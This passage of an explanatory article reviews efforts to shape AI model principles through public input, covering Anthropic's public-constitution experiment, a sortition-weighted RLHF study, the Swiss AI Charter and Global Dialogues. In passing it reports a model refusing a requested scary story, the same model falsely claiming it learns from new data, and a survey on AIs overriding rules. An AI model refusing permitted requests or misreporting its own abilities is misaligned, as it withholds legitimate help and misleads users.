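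BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer. Anthropic describes the difference in bias as "clear but small" in its post, but is more upbeat in its policy memo on the research, where it writes that public input can make "meaningful and positive differences" to behavior. Bias fell especially far for disability, which the researchers link to the public's emphasis on accessibility. That explanation is plausible but doesn't cover most of the other categories. The comparison also rests on one final model per list, so nobody knows how much bias scores would vary between two models trained on the same list.

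The researchers also compared the models' answers to opinion polls with those of Americans. The public model's answers matched those of every political group less closely than the other model's did, by 2 to 3 points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, which is consistent with the public's principles on impartiality. If they are right, resemblance to public opinion is a poor test of whether a model follows public guidelines.

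### What behavior proves about wording

Both models had the same training data, settings and random seed. Apart from chance, any difference between them must come from the two lists of principles, but the experiment can't show which principle caused it. Two of the researchers wrote prompts to bring out differences, and the results are suggestive at best.

When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the model trained on Anthropic's list wrote one. The researchers point to the public principle "Choose the response that is least scary". Whoever proposed it may have been thinking of threatening chatbots, but it makes no exception for a user who wants to be scared. Someone who had read only the two lists might have expected both models to refuse, because Anthropic's list also includes an instruction for the grader to choose the response that would be "most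 unobjectionable if shared with children".

In another example, the researchers asked both models whether they could learn new things. The public model replied "Absolutely!" and claimed that it got smarter with more data, while the other correctly said that it didn't learn from new experiences. The researchers connect the public model's answer to a principle favoring responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement", but the answer also breaks the public's principles on truthfulness. The list doesn't rank its principles, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

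The clearest match is with one of the few conditional principles, which favors asking for clarification when the question is unclear. When a user said the weather was "really squirbly", the public model replied with a question about the word's meaning. The other model replied only that it didn't know.

A model's good behavior is weak evidence that a clause is specific, because the model fills gaps with what it already learned. For example, a model trained on a "most acceptable" principle might tell a parent to cool a child's burn, even though the principle doesn't settle that case. A control model trained on "Choose the better response" would show how much the grader can do without guidance. If the control model behaved the same way, the public wording would have added little. To test a single principle, the team could remove it and train again. Comparing graders from different companies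 would help show whether the wording leads them to the same answer.

Some decisions that shaped the models were not in either list. Early versions responded to "hey" by apologizing for their previous inappropriate and harmful responses, because the training rewarded harmlessness much more than helpfulness. The team fixed this by changing the weight given to each. It also used the same collection of prompts for both lists, which Anthropic calls "likely a mistake", since some public principles may not have been relevant to those prompts. For example, a principle about disabilities can't have much effect on a model if hardly any of the training conversations involve disabilities.

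Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. They suggest asking the public for more structured principles, or for judgments on particular cases.

### Forty questions for every principle

Three years later, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used the 75 principles to test models that had never been trained on them. Their paper, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, studied whether a more representative group of raters produces a different model. Their data came from 1,394 people who had scored chatbot answers and given demographic details. The researchers used sortition, the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies, to draw a panel of 145 that roughly matched US adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion.

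One model learned only from the panel. Another learned from everyone, but each rater counted in proportion to π_i, the chance that the lottery would pick that person. If L_i is the model's average error in predicting rater i's preferences, the second model's training minimized

(π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + ... + πₙLₙ) / 145

This equals the average of the panel's error over all the panels that the lottery could have drawn.

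The principles were too general to use as test questions, so GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each, or 3,000 in total. It then ranked the models' answers, repeating each ranking five times. Among the largest models, the one trained on the panel beat the one trained on all raters equally in 62% of comparisons, while the weighted model beat the equally trained one in only 52%.

If better representation explained the panel's advantage, the weighted model should have gained about as much, since its training reflects the average panel. Part of the advantage may come from the particular panel drawn, or from training repeatedly on a small dataset. To check for the effect of repetition, the researchers shortened the panel model's training. The order of the models stayed the same, and the gaps shrank a little. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the US, so how well they represent the Americans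 who wrote the principles is also debatable.

The five rankings agreed quite well on which answer was best, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. But they all came from GPT-5.2, so the figure measures how consistently one model applies the principles. GPT-5.2 had also written the questions, so the same model interpreted "most worthwhile" in 40 situations and judged the answers. The top-ranked answer may still break the principle, because the rankings only compare answers with each other.

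### The Swiss AI Charter

Apertus is a family of open language models that Swiss universities released in 2025. Its developers wrote their own principles, the Swiss AI Charter, drawing on values such as neutrality, consensus-building and respect for cultural diversity. They then recruited 163 Swiss residents, showed them the charter's 11 articles one at a time, and asked how far chatbots should follow each (*Apertus*, 2025).

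| Article | What it covers | Agreement, leaving out neutral answers | Answered "always" or "definitely yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Verified facts and sound reasoning | 99.4% | 87.1% |
| 4 | Safety and refusing harmful requests | 98.9% | 91.3% |
| 5 | Handling trade-offs openly | 97.5% | 67.6% |
| 10 | Keeping humans in control and independent | 96.7% | 70.2% |
| 6 | Educating without giving licensed advice | 92.6% | 61.8% |

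The developers report average agreement of 97.3%, although the 11 rates in their table average 96.4%. When neutral answers are counted in the total, about 91% of responses supported the articles. The supporting responses include "usually" and "probably yes", and some people who gave these answers may have had exceptions in mind that the charter doesn't contain.

Article 6, which comes closest to setting a definite limit, got the lowest agreement. The gap is only a few points in a small sample, so it is weak evidence that specificity lowers support.

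Even an article with such high approval can be read in different ways. One of the three clauses in Article 10 has the AI "prevent unhealthy dependencies by supporting human independence in decision-making". Suppose a user describes two job offers and asks which to take. One reader might let the assistant recommend an offer, since the user still decides. Another might want it only to help the user compare them. Both readers could have voted for the article. Respondents also voted on each article as a whole, so the figures don't show support for individual clauses.

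During training, the developers used the charter only for controversial topics. For everything else, they relied on an existing model that had learned from millions of human and AI preferences. On controversial topics, another model, Qwen3-32B, read the whole charter and scored each answer from 1 to 9. The developers had numbered the clauses so that Qwen3-32B could base its evaluations on the text, but they told it to give only a score, without thinking or explaining. A score of 6 therefore doesn't show which clause the answer violated, if any.

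The training then rewarded each answer by how many of ten reference answers to the same prompt it matched or beat. As with Anthropic's comparisons, an answer could do well just by being better than poor alternatives. To check the judge, the developers had a model make good answers progressively worse and tested whether the scores fell. This test shows that the judge can recognize a worse answer, but it might have been able to do that without the charter.

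### From dialogues to evaluations

The dialogue method from the 2023 grants is still in use, though less for drafting clauses. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* describes a series of 15- to 60-minute sessions run on Remesh with participants from Prolific, as Collective Dialogues did. The organization's *Democracy and AI* reports six such sessions in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries.

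Much of the output describes attitudes. For example, 28% of participants thought an AI system should go against existing rules or authorities if it worked out that the result would be better. A developer could learn from this that many people would tolerate such behavior, but not which rules they have in mind or what they count as better. Small differences in the question may matter too. In the organization's review of the year, 58% thought AI could make better decisions for them than local elected representatives. Agnew, the organization's research director, gives 37% for a similar question about government representatives.

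Agnew describes using the answers as "ground truth" for evaluating models, including tests of how well a model predicts what people in a particular group would say. These tests can show that a model misrepresents a community, but not whether it follows instructions the community has approved.

A second project, Weval, comes closer to behavior guidelines by turning public priorities into tests. About 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives took part in a process on political bias that produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging answers. The organization reports over 70% consensus across the political groups on what counts as bias. Attaching criteria to prompts gives a judge much more specific guidance than "be unbiased", but the results still depend on the judge, and the organization has warned that AI judges are fragile and prone to bias.

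The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used findings from Global Dialogues to question their assumptions and plan evaluations. It doesn't name a guideline or model that changed as a result. Other groups are also running deliberations. Stanford CDDRL, a research center on democracy, reports that 503 people from the US and India took part in an online forum in November 2025, with expert question sessions and small-group discussions.

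### What companies have adopted

Public input has had very different effects depending on who received it:

| Public input | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| A principle on disability rights from Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic adopted it for Claude in 2024 |
| The Swiss survey | Supported a charter that the developers had already written and then used in training |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | Informed a staff review, which adopted some changes |
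| Global Dialogues | Informed evaluation plans, by the organizers' account |
| The three Collective Dialogues policies | Published, with no known adoption of a clause by a company |

In March 2026, seven months after its survey, OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in "public feedback mechanisms like collective alignment". Public input works more like consultation than legislation, because the company chooses which proposals to accept.

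When Anthropic published its experiment in October 2023, Claude still used the list of principles written by staff. Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, according to its March 2024 model card for Claude 3. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, contrasts the earlier short set of principles with the new document's extended explanation of why Claude should behave in certain ways. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the text in training to create synthetic data and rank responses.

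Anthropic credits its own staff, outside reviewers and several Claude models with contributions to the document. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* mentions outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy. Their advice is outside input, but not a public vote. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* also describes asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Many wanted more time for life outside work, which is useful for the company to know but hard to translate into a specific guideline.

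Anthropic prefers broad principles because, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), models need to understand why the company wants certain behavior in order to use good judgment in new situations. A broad principle with a page of reasons gives a model more guidance than "most acceptable" does. But the length and style that help the model can also make the text harder for the public to read. Anthropic says it wrote the constitution primarily for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, argues that if the company considers the text inaccessible to the public, it should have written a more suitable version for them.

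People could judge parts of the document without reading all of it. In one of its examples, a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to combine, and Claude should assume good intentions and answer. If a user asks for instructions for making a dangerous gas at home, Claude should be more hesitant. Anthropic could show both requests to a representative sample, with possible answers, and ask at what point Claude should become more hesitant.
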